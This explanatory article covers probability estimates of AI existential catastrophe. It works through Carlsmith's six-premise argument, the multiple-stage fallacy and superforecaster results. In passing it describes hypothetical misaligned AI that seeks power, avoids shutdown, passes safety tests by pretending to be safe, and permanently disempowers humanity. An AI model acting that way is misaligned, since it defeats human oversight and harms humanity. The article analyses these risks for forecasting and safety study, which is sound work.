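# Model-derived estimates of AI catastrophe and all-things-considered credences

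## Three kinds of probability people report for AI catastrophe

Researchers, executives and commentators often state a probability that artificial intelligence will lead to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of them call this number "p(doom)" in conversation. Published values run from under 1% to above 95%. Much of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but some of it comes from people answering different questions. One person reports the result of a calculation, another reports a personal judgement, and a third reports a final belief that accounts for other people's views. The same person can have all three numbers, and they can differ several-fold.

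A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, as a measure of belief. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that something will happen has a credence of 0.8 in it. Philosophers often connect credence to action through betting. In the simplest version, a person with a credence of 0.04 in a claim should be willing to pay up to $4 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. The connection is loose, since a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may turn down a bet she thinks is good, and nobody could collect on human extinction. The ticket is still useful because a forecaster who has made several different calculations about a claim has to settle on a single highest price she would pay.

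### One forecaster, three numbers

Take an invented forecaster, Ines, who wants a probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She starts from an argument with four premises, and gives each a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones hold:

- Developers build AI systems that outperform people at most research and planning: 80%.
- Some of those systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend and cannot readily correct: 50%.
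- The systems gain so much power that people cannot stop them: 25%.
- The loss of control is permanent, and bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe: 50%.

Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%. This is a model output, a number that an explicit argument or calculation produces from chosen inputs, whether or not anyone believes it. Splitting a claim into steps and multiplying their probabilities is called premise decomposition, which Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI made familiar in this field.

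Each figure after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one claim assuming another is true. The 25% is Ines's probability that AI systems, if they exist and have unintended aims, will overpower people. Her probability that all three things happen is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%.

People who quote a p(doom) often don't say what they are supposing. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several things the expression can mean. It may be the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years. It may also be the chance that we die soon after artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) arrives, supposing that it does. The supposition makes little difference for Ines, whose argument gives 5% outright and 6.25% if developers build the systems in her first premise. If she had given that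 premise a probability of 20%, the conditional figure would still be 6.25%, but the outright figure would be 1.25%.

Ines doesn't believe the 5% her argument gives. Before she built it, she would have said about 10%, and she traces the difference to her premises, which describe only one route to catastrophe. AI systems that do exactly what a reckless or malicious owner wants could also cause one, but her second premise excludes that case. Her doubt about whether the argument is adequate, as distinct from doubt about the numbers she put into it, is called model uncertainty. She decides there is an 80% chance that the argument is good enough to rely on. For the other 20%, she needs a fallback probability, the probability she assigns to catastrophe if the argument is unsound. She gets it from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. Hers consists of encounters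 in which one group had an overwhelming technological lead over another, and by her rough count the weaker group permanently lost control of its future in one out of five. Her overall probability is therefore 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it. With a fallback probability of 1%, the same calculation would have lowered her estimate from 5% to 4.2%.

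The 8% is Ines's independent impression, which is what she would believe after weighing all the arguments but without deferring to what others believe. She then reads that a panel of forecasters, whose record she respects, has a median of 2%. She already knows the panel's arguments and has given them the weight she thinks they deserve, but she has no good reason to think she judged them better than the panel did. She gives the panel's figure two thirds of the weight and her own one third, which makes 2/3 × 2% + 1/3 × 8% = 4%. This is her all-things-considered credence, her final belief after allowing for model error, base rates and the views of others, so her price for the ticket is $4.

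Ines's final figure of 4% is close to her argument's 5% only by coincidence. She thinks the argument understates the risk by more than a third, and her own estimate was 8% before she halved it in light of other people's opinions. Someone who saw only the 5% and the 4% might suppose that she trusts the argument and took a point off for modesty.

Ines can also keep three numbers for one event without being inconsistent. She would be inconsistent if she held both 8% and 4% as credences at the same time. At 8% she would pay $8 for a ticket worth $100 if the catastrophe happens, and at 4% she would pay $96 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't, so she would spend $104 to get a certain $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how they use it to argue that a person's credences must be consistent with one another. Ines avoids this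 loss because she would buy tickets only at prices based on her 4%. Her 8% is the credence she would have if she set the panel's opinion aside, and her 5% is the probability that four premises imply.

### Two distinctions that people merge

The probability an argument yields can differ from what its author thinks, and what the author thinks can change after deferring to others. For Ines, the argument yields 5%, the estimate before deferring is 8%, and the estimate afterward is 4%. The common contrast between a raw number and an adjusted one conflates these two differences.

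An independent impression can therefore include much that is not in the model. Ines's includes a hunch, a suspicion that her premises are incomplete, and a base rate. It excludes deference, which means changing one's credence because other people hold a view, apart from the reasons they give. If a panel member points out a safeguard that Ines had overlooked, and she lowers the probability she gives her third premise, her independent impression changes because she has learned something about AI. If she learns only that the panel said 2%, and she moves toward that figure, she is deferring.

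The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression* makes the same distinction. It defines an independent impression as a belief formed without deferring to the beliefs of others, and an all-things-considered belief as one that allows for such deference.

Not everybody uses the second phrase that way. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones rather than the chance of catastrophe, also needs two sets of numbers. Its 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* contrasts "model outputs" with "all-things-considered forecasts", which are the forecasters' predictions of what will really happen, including adjustments to the model outputs. For example, in the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecaster Eli Lifland moved his median date for the full automation of coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. His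 main reasons were that the model probably contains undiscovered mistakes and that it leaves out possible shortages of training data. Under the definitions above, someone who adjusted only for such doubts about the model would have arrived at an independent impression.

Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, also uses the phrase "inside view", but for a different step. He multiplies the probabilities in a chain of claims about AI and calls the result, 42.22%, his inside view. He then gives 60% of the weight to the much lower median of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, and reports the resulting 17.42% as his all-things-considered figure. The 42.22% is both the output of the chain and the only figure he gives for his own opinion before this adjustment, so a reader cannot tell whether he would believe it if he had never heard of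 the superforecasters.

Lifland and Robins both say "all things considered", but their adjustments are not directly comparable, because Lifland's corrects for a model's faults and Robins's gives weight to other people's judgement.

### Why "inside view" and "outside view" are poor labels

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and at first they had a fairly clear meaning. An inside view is a prediction from the details of the case, and an outside view ignores those details and uses an estimate from a class of similar past cases. The LessWrong entry *Inside/Outside View* gives the example of someone who can do 20% of a project per day. The inside view is that the project will take five days. If all their earlier projects were finished just before the deadline, and this deadline is 30 days away, the outside view is that it will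 take 30 days.

People have since come to use these terms much more broadly. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, listed what he had heard people call an outside view. Besides reference classes, his list includes extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods by feel, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to a large group, and finding a claim too weird. His list for "inside view" is about as mixed, with both detailed causal models and deference to a few trusted people. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both lists. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. He worried that the other methods were gaining undeserved credibility from reference classes, whose good reputation came from studies of forecasting.

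The terms "outside view" and "inside view" are ambiguous when people report a probability of catastrophe, as Ines's case shows. If someone asks for her outside view, she could fairly answer 20%, the base rate from her reference class, which raised her estimate, or 2%, the panel's median, which lowered it. Her inside view might be the 5% that her premises imply or the 8% that she would believe on her own.

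Kokotajlo proposed dropping both terms and naming the method instead. A reviewer on LessWrong, where the essay appeared, replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that it is better to ask speakers what they mean. Another reader kept using the terms for what seemed a real divide between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo agreed that the reviewer's milder rule was sensible but stood by his own.

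Even if that reader is right, the divide between patterns and mechanisms doesn't match either distinction that matters here. Ines used a mechanism to get her 5% and a pattern to get her 20%, both before deferring to anybody. The terms may be useful elsewhere, but someone who publishes a probability does better to write "model output", "base rate", "independent impression" or "after deferring to" a named group.

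### The order of work

A forecaster can get all three probabilities in six steps: derive an estimate from a model, check it, allow for error, record the result, defer to others' views, and report the numbers. The order of the steps matters more than it may seem.

The forecaster derives an estimate first because other people can inspect an explicit argument, then checks the result against a direct judgement and against other ways of splitting up the claim. For Ines, the gap between 5% and 10% was the clue that her premises had left out a route to catastrophe. Without it, she would have had little idea how much to allow for error. Some people have an independent impression but no model output, which is acceptable as long as they say so.

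Ines has to record her own estimate before she defers to the panel, because after a week of thinking about its 2% she may no longer be able to reconstruct what she would have believed without it. Other people need the earlier figure too. If the panel later asks for her number to average with its own and she gives the 4%, which already reflects the panel's 2%, the panel will count its own opinion twice.

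Ines decides how much weight to give other people's views only after forming her own estimate. A usable report would name the event and the date and label each number: "existential catastrophe from AI by 2100: 4% all things considered, 8% before deferring to a forecasting panel, 5% from my four-premise argument."

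## Deriving a probability from a chain of premises

Ines's four premises resemble a longer argument that Joseph Carlsmith published while working for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave a credence to each of six premises and multiplied the credences to get a probability of about 5% that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave reasons for almost all of the credences, so readers can see how he reached 5% and change any they disagree with. He also gave two higher figures for nearly the same event, neither of which came from the multiplication.

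### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems, which are AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They understand the world well enough to foresee how gaining or losing power would affect those plans.

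Carlsmith worries that power helps with almost any objective, so a system that pursues the wrong one has a reason to acquire money and computers, and to avoid being switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. He counts power-seeking as misaligned only if it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives, so his argument doesn't cover an AI that seizes power because its owner told it to.

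Each premise concerns the period up to 2070, and each credence after the first supposes that the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway: 40%.
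4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The first number is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, drawing on his colleagues' research and on expert opinion. He doesn't defend it in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. The second is based on his view that many of the jobs people want AI to do would need planning and an understanding of the wider world. The remaining 20% mainly reflects the possibility that collections of specialized systems could do those jobs without amounting to an APS system.

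Carlsmith found the third premise hard to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but the premise only concerns situations the system will actually encounter, which developers can partly control. He also expected testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, and fear of liability or regulation to discourage companies from deploying systems they had doubts about. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but he considered this a fairly specific behavior that depends on the system caring about being deployed and not getting caught. For these reasons, he gave the premise a probability below 50%.

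On the fourth premise, Carlsmith thought smaller accidents would probably come first and give people a chance to react. He doubted that everyone would react well, since the least cautious developers could press ahead and put pressure on the rest. The fifth premise covers a very large jump, from $1 trillion in damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas by his reckoning, to humanity losing control of its future. He had thought least about the sixth premise.

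### What the multiplication gives

Multiplying the first two credences gives 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, or 52%, so Carlsmith thought it slightly more likely than not that by 2070 people would be able to build APS systems and would have strong reasons to do so. Multiplying by the third credence reduces this to 20.8%, the fourth to 13.5% and the fifth to 5.4%. The sixth brings it to 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%.

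| Premise | Credence | This and all earlier premises true | Final total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
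| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The intermediate results are also forecasts. Anyone who accepts the first four credences is committed to a greater than one in eight chance that misaligned AI will cause more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070, whatever credence they give the last two premises.

The total changes in proportion to the credence in each premise, so doubling premise 3 from 40% to 80% doubles the total to 10.3%. Adding the same number of percentage points changes the total more when the credence is low. Raising premise 3 by ten points brings the total to 6.4%, whereas raising premise 1 by ten points brings it to 5.9%.

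As the last column of the table shows, changing any single premise can raise the total to just under 13% at most. Someone who thinks the probability is 50% must therefore disagree with Carlsmith about several premises. Six premises at 89% each would produce that total. A very low number is much easier to reach, because changing one premise is enough. Cutting premise 5 from 40% to 4% brings the total down to 0.5% if the others stay the same.

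### Each credence supposes the earlier premises

The probabilities of claims that depend on one another can be multiplied if each probability is conditional on the earlier claims. For any three claims A, B and C, the probability that all are true equals P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). This formula is exact, so any error in Carlsmith's product has to come from the credences.

It is easy to enter an unconditional probability where the formula needs a conditional one. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4, like Ines's 25% for her third premise, is the probability given that the earlier premises are true. Multiplying it by his probabilities for the first three premises gives a 13.5% unconditional chance of $1 trillion of damage by this route. A reader who entered 13.5% for premise 4 would get a total of 1.1%, which is too low because it discounts for the first three premises twice.

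A reader could make a similar mistake with premise 5 by giving it a very low probability because she expects governments to intervene after the first serious accidents. Premise 5 is conditional on AI having already caused more than $1 trillion of damage, so whatever governments did after earlier accidents was not enough to prevent it. Carlsmith thought they might still do better next time, but the failure should make her less confident in them than she was at the start.

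An objection from the philosopher David Thorstad illustrates how to decide which premise a doubt applies to. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for worrying about power-seeking AI needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defenses establishes one. Instrumental convergence isn't on Carlsmith's list of premises, but premise 3 relies on it, because a system with faulty objectives poses this danger only if it would seek power. A reader who agrees with Thorstad should therefore lower her probability for premise 3, perhaps by a lot. She has much less reason to lower her probability for premise 4, which already assumes that premise 3 is true.

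Carlsmith warned that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and may therefore treat the premises as less connected than they are. He also worried about the number of premises. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so a longer list tends to produce a lower final probability. Someone who would give a step 90%, but splits it into three parts and gives each 90%, ends up with 73%. With very few premises, though, people can overlook that several separate things have to go wrong.

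As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises: APS systems are feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). This again gives about 5%. The agreement is weak confirmation, since he had tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions and admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

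The two versions also give slightly different figures before rounding, 4.6% for the shorter and 5.1% for the longer. The shorter version's figure should not be lower, because it drops the requirement that people have strong incentives to build the systems, and any future in which all six premises are true also satisfies the three. A difference of half a percentage point is small for numbers this rough, but it suggests that the decimal places are not meaningful.

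### Why the product is a lower bound

Carlsmith described estimates based on his premises as lower bounds, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A developer might accidentally release a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. A system that lacked one of the three APS properties might still seek power.

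The probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI has two parts, and the product covers only the first:

P(catastrophe) = 5.1% + 94.9% × P(catastrophe if at least one premise is false)

The 94.9% is the probability that at least one premise is false. Carlsmith didn't estimate the last term separately, but he wrote that he would probably raise his total by "a percentage point or two" to cover such scenarios, and called this adjustment "especially unprincipled". Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter (2021) likewise described 5% as a lower bound that Carlsmith would raise by another couple of points.

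The adjustment brings the figure to 6% or 7%. It implies that Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 1% to 2% if at least one premise is false. That fits his remark that he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one was false. Someone who thinks dangerous AI could easily arise in other ways should make a larger adjustment, even if she accepts all six of his credences.

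Even the 6% or 7% leaves out some catastrophes that people may have in mind when they ask for a p(doom). Carlsmith excluded cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, cases in which misaligned AI causes a catastrophe without seeking power, and anything after 2070. His estimate would have been higher if he had chosen a later date or assumed that developers would build sufficiently advanced systems.

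The 5.1% figure is a lower bound in the sense that someone who holds Carlsmith's six credences can't consistently assign a lower probability to the broader event. If those credences are too high, the right figure could be well below 5%.

### How firmly he held the numbers

Carlsmith described his credences as "subjective, unstable" and asked readers to hold them very lightly. He didn't define the premises precisely enough to settle bets on them in a prediction market. Two people could disagree about premise 3 simply because they interpreted "much harder" differently. He thought the overall probability of permanent disempowerment was less ambiguous than the individual premises.

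He also ran the chain with low-end and high-end estimates, and the total ranged from 1% or less to about 40%. Estimates for each premise don't have to be extreme to produce a range that wide, since six premises at 46% each give about 1% and six at 86% each give about 40%.

When he instead sampled at random from a range for each premise, the results varied less, because a random draw rarely picks six high values or six low ones together. But he noted that this method misses some of the correlations between premises. If Carlsmith was too optimistic about how carefully companies and governments behave, for example, the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 should all be higher, which could move the final estimate a good part of the way to the top of its range.

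His central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He took this as another reason not to put much weight on the figure, though he added that a higher risk might be the more worrying possibility.

Carlsmith also had two broader "outside view" doubts. The first was that his argument describes a very specific way for the future to go, and he sensed that such visions usually turn out to be wrong. The second was that most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI, which could have distorted his thinking in ways that are hard to correct. He said he had tried to "hazily incorporate" both into the probabilities he reported.

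The 5% is a model output, but its inputs already include some allowance for the poor record of similar arguments and for the bias of Carlsmith's social circle. A reader who halves it because dramatic forecasts are usually wrong may be making the same correction twice. She can't tell how much Carlsmith had already corrected, because he didn't record what his credences would have been without the allowance.

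### From 5% to above 10%

In a March 2022 talk at Harvard, available as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith presented the report's six credences from April 2021. He said he had since raised his numbers, especially for premises 2 through 5, and was now above 10%, but had not "pinned down" the new estimates.

The increase did not require large changes to the individual probabilities. For example, if he had raised premises 2 through 5 to 90%, 50%, 75% and 50% and left the other two alone, the total would have been 10.4%. These numbers are invented, and many other combinations would work as well. He also told the audience he was concerned that using so many premises was pushing his answer down, but he didn't say whether this had contributed to the increase.

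In May 2022 he added a note to the report giving his "overall probability" of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 as above 10%. Taken literally, this figure replaces the 6% or 7%, which also covered scenarios outside the six premises. But in the question session after his talk, he had given "above 10%" as his credence that all six premises were true, which would make it a replacement for the 5%. Both statements can be correct, since "above 10%" has no upper limit, but we can't tell from them exactly how much his estimate changed.

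Carlsmith does not seem to have published a revised set of premises afterward. In 2023 he released a shorter version of the report, written for an Oxford University Press essay collection. Its conclusion describes the steps in words rather than numbers. He thought it more likely than not that powerful AI agents would become feasible in his lifetime, expected strong incentives to build them, and found it "quite plausible" that making them safe would be difficult. He put the risk at greater than 10%, this time for living to see AI permanently disempower humanity. That event is close to the one in the original report, but it has no fixed date and leaves out premise 6.

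This appears to be the latest figure he has published. When he moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the typical person there. This shows he was still concerned, but converting it into a probability would require knowing what the typical person at Anthropic believes.

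Carlsmith reached his three figures in different ways. The 5% follows from six published credences, and other people have since put their own numbers on the same premises. The 6% or 7% adds a rough allowance for other ways AI could seize power. The figure above 10% is a credence he reported without a calculation, so a reader who disagrees with it can't tell which premise to dispute. It also may not be an independent impression, because he told his audience at Harvard that he was making some allowance for how much other people disagreed, though not in any principled way.

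### Mapping pathways without a probability

Some researchers describe the steps to a catastrophe without assigning probabilities to them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider several starting points: AI systems with misaligned objectives, people who use AI to do harm, failures inside organizations, and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. For each, they ask what would have to happen, and which safeguards would have to fail, for it to end in human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment.

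Sienicki and Sienicki's example of a sudden disaster looks a lot like a chain of premises: AI does serious damage, the damage spreads, attempts to stop it fail, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and people can neither preserve nor rebuild what they need for a viable future. They insist that each step needs its own evidence or theoretical argument. For example, evidence that AI could bring down communications networks would not show that everyone would die, because people live in many different places and some could adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate a probability of extinction.

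They also reject any universal formula that calculates the risk from AI by multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because those factors matter to different degrees in different scenarios. For instance, a person can do severe harm with an AI system that has very little autonomy. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Carlsmith's calculation, because he multiplies the conditional probabilities of successive events in one type of scenario and says that he has left out other types.

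One of their scenarios shows how much a single chain can leave out. People and institutions might gradually hand over important decisions to AI until they could no longer realistically take them back. This could happen without a sudden disaster, so premise 4, which requires $1 trillion of damage, might never come true. It might also involve no power-seeking by AI, in which case even Carlsmith's 6% or 7% would not include it.

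To get an overall probability from a map like this, a forecaster would need a conditional probability for every step of every pathway and an estimate of how much the pathways overlap. Suppose she gave one pathway 5% and another 4%. If the two could never occur together, the probability of at least one would be 9%. If the second occurred only in futures where the first did too, it would be 5%. Adding steps to a pathway lowers its probability, while adding pathways to the map raises the total or leaves it unchanged, so the total depends heavily on how many steps and pathways she includes.

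Carlsmith gave numbers even though he knew his evidence was thin. He thought a phrase like "significant risk" would communicate his best guess less well, and that definite credences would help people find out where they disagreed. Those are good reasons to publish the numbers, but they don't make them more accurate. Premises 3 and 5 lower his final probability the most, and he assigned each 40% by weighing arguments, with no record of similar cases to check the figure against.

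## Checking the result against direct judgements and other breakdowns

A forecaster who has no past cases to compare her premises with can still check the total by estimating the probability of catastrophe directly, or by breaking the claim into different premises and seeing whether the total changes. It often does, because the number of premises affects the total even when each credence looks reasonable. Hardly anyone can tell whether a claim about future AI should get a credence of 90% or 80%, but ten premises at 90% each give a total of 35%, and ten at 80% each give 11%.

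### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that people who list stages and multiply their probabilities tend to get estimates that are too low. He gave three reasons, all of which Carlsmith later acknowledged as weaknesses in his own method: people update too little on the earlier stages, are reluctant to assign very high probabilities, and neglect other routes to the same outcome. Yudkowsky thought that people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially reluctant to assign high probabilities, and that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to add more stages.

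His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each 50%, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

The article *Multiple stage fallacy* draws a narrower lesson from this case. Silver may have been right to start with a low number, since Trump's success surprised many people. His more likely mistake was giving a candidate who had already passed four stages only a 50% chance at each of the last two. Correcting that alone would have raised his total from 1.6% to 4.6%, so it doesn't explain most of the gap between his forecast and the outcome.

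The failure to revise can matter more when one unknown affects several premises. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that governments and companies will handle dangerous AI badly. She would give each of three premises 80% if they handle it badly and 20% if they handle it well. Her overall probability for each premise is then 38%, and multiplying the three together gives 5.5%. The correct probability that all three are true is 0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.2³, or 15.9%. Once two premises have come true, she should be 87% sure that people are handling AI badly and give the remaining premise 72%.

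Yudkowsky's worst example was a post by the programmer Jeff Kaufman on whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered that his probabilities had been conditional all along, that he knew of only one plausible route to revival, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He accepted that it is very hard to imagine having watched the earlier steps succeed. He also admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

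Kaufman still thought the method was good. Someone who guesses directly at a large, uncertain question has little information to work with and can easily forget how many things must go right. Listing the steps helps counter the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their plans to go more smoothly than they do. He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete each step toward a purchase, and that multiplying these estimates works much better than guessing the final share. But businesses can usually measure their steps, so their success shows that multiplication works with good inputs, which nobody has for Carlsmith's premise 5.

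Breaking a claim up can also push an estimate too high. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* discusses arguments that list many ways for something to happen. If a forecaster names ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 40%. People who are reluctant to give probabilities as high as 95% are often reluctant to give ones as low as 0.1% too, so a long enough list of routes will lead them to an alarmingly high combined estimate.

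### The reviews by Soares and Lifland

Carlsmith's reviewers put their own numbers on his argument, and their totals ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to above 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares used the three-premise version and gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought this was too low, partly because some catastrophes would not fit the premises.

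He then tried the six-premise version, expecting a lower figure, and got 69%, a drop of eight percentage points even though he was on guard against this effect. That drop is small compared with the 72-point gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, most of which comes from disagreements about the world. Soares expected powerful AI sooner, and he doubted that an AI would ever be capable enough to do $1 trillion of damage but too weak to disempower humanity. He also doubted that people would learn from such an accident, since governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous even after the Covid-19 pandemic. Carlsmith replied that if an AI killed 50 million people, he could readily imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing clusters.

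Soares nevertheless suspected that the form of the argument had produced Carlsmith's 5%. Someone trying to look reasonably uncertain about every premise will assign each about 50%, which gives about 1.5% with six premises and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two, which is some evidence for Soares's suspicion, but many honest estimates would also fall in so wide a range. And Carlsmith's own three-premise version gave a result well below 12.5%.

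Soares cared less about shortening the list than about which outcome should require a list of conditions. Carlsmith's argument treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires every condition to hold, so a single failed premise is enough for survival by that route. Soares thought survival was the outcome that required this. As an illustration, he supposed that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent, safety-conscious research culture (60%), which gives it a probability of 22.5%. He stressed that these were not his real numbers. For someone who assigns 50% to each of three conditions, the probability of catastrophe is 12.5% if catastrophe requires all three and 87.5% if survival does.

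Carlsmith found this helpful but did not accept that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, or people might manage with less than 20 years. If we assume that humanity is sure to survive when all three conditions hold, and has a 60% chance (a made-up figure) when at least one fails, its overall chance is 22.5% + 77.5% × 60%, or 69%. The result of Soares's example therefore depends much more on whether all three conditions are necessary than on any of the three probabilities.

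Carlsmith also argued that some claims require several separate things to happen, however they are phrased. For example, a forecaster should multiply probabilities to assess a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He thought the skill lay in choosing the right divisions and in making any factor that affects several premises a premise of its own. In the earlier example, the forecaster would make "people handle dangerous AI badly" a separate premise and calculate the total both for the case where it is true and for the case where it is false.

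Eli Lifland, the forecaster who later worked on the AI Futures Project's timelines, made a related complaint in his own review. He compared the problem to a board game, in which good players think about which positions would give them a strong chance of winning. For AI, such a position would be one in which no company or country is going to release a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland thought that when people instead ask whether a particular system will cause a catastrophe, they forget how many developers there are and how hard it is to stop all of them. This makes them reluctant to give later premises the very high probabilities that may be warranted.

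Carlsmith agreed that such a stable state was important but thought estimating the chance of a good future was too broad a task, because it would include misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland's own six credences multiply to 30%, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35% to 40%. His numbers, like Soares's, show that using six premises doesn't force a low answer. They are weaker evidence about readers who have never heard of the problem.

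### Superforecasters and the same six premises

The forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. Open Philanthropy funded the work with a $231,000 contract. The forecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could revise their forecasts one last time in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists the final medians beside Carlsmith's own numbers.

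| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
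| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final medians for premises 1 to 3 multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For premises 4 to 6, given the first three, their medians multiply to 0.5% and his credences to 25%. Their lower overall estimate therefore comes entirely from the last three premises, which concern what happens once dangerous systems are feasible and attractive to deploy. Part of this disagreement may not be about forecasting, since Carlsmith considers premise 6, on whether a future without human control would be so bad, largely a question of ethics. With his 95% for that premise, the superforecasters' product for all six would be 0.5%.

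The group's final answer for the whole chain was 1%, five times the product of its medians for the individual premises. This gap is not clear evidence of the multiple-stage fallacy, because in the earlier round it ran the other way, with a product of 0.9% and a stated median of 0.3%. The product of the medians can also differ from the median for the whole chain without any forecaster making a mistake. Suppose three forecasters give two premises 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

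Testing for the fallacy requires comparing the product of each person's premises with their overall judgement. The survey asked for that judgement too, and for some forecasters the two figures are far apart. One AI expert's premises multiply to 0.4%, but they put the overall probability at 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, but they gave 5%. Other forecasters gave a total that matched their product, and one with a product of 16% gave 12%. In the largest gaps, the product is lower than the overall judgement, as Yudkowsky would expect, though gaps that large could also mean that a forecaster misread one of the questions.

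The superforecasters also answered questions that allow a rougher check. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it exists by then, a 6% chance that losing control of it will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, more than twice the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's chain.

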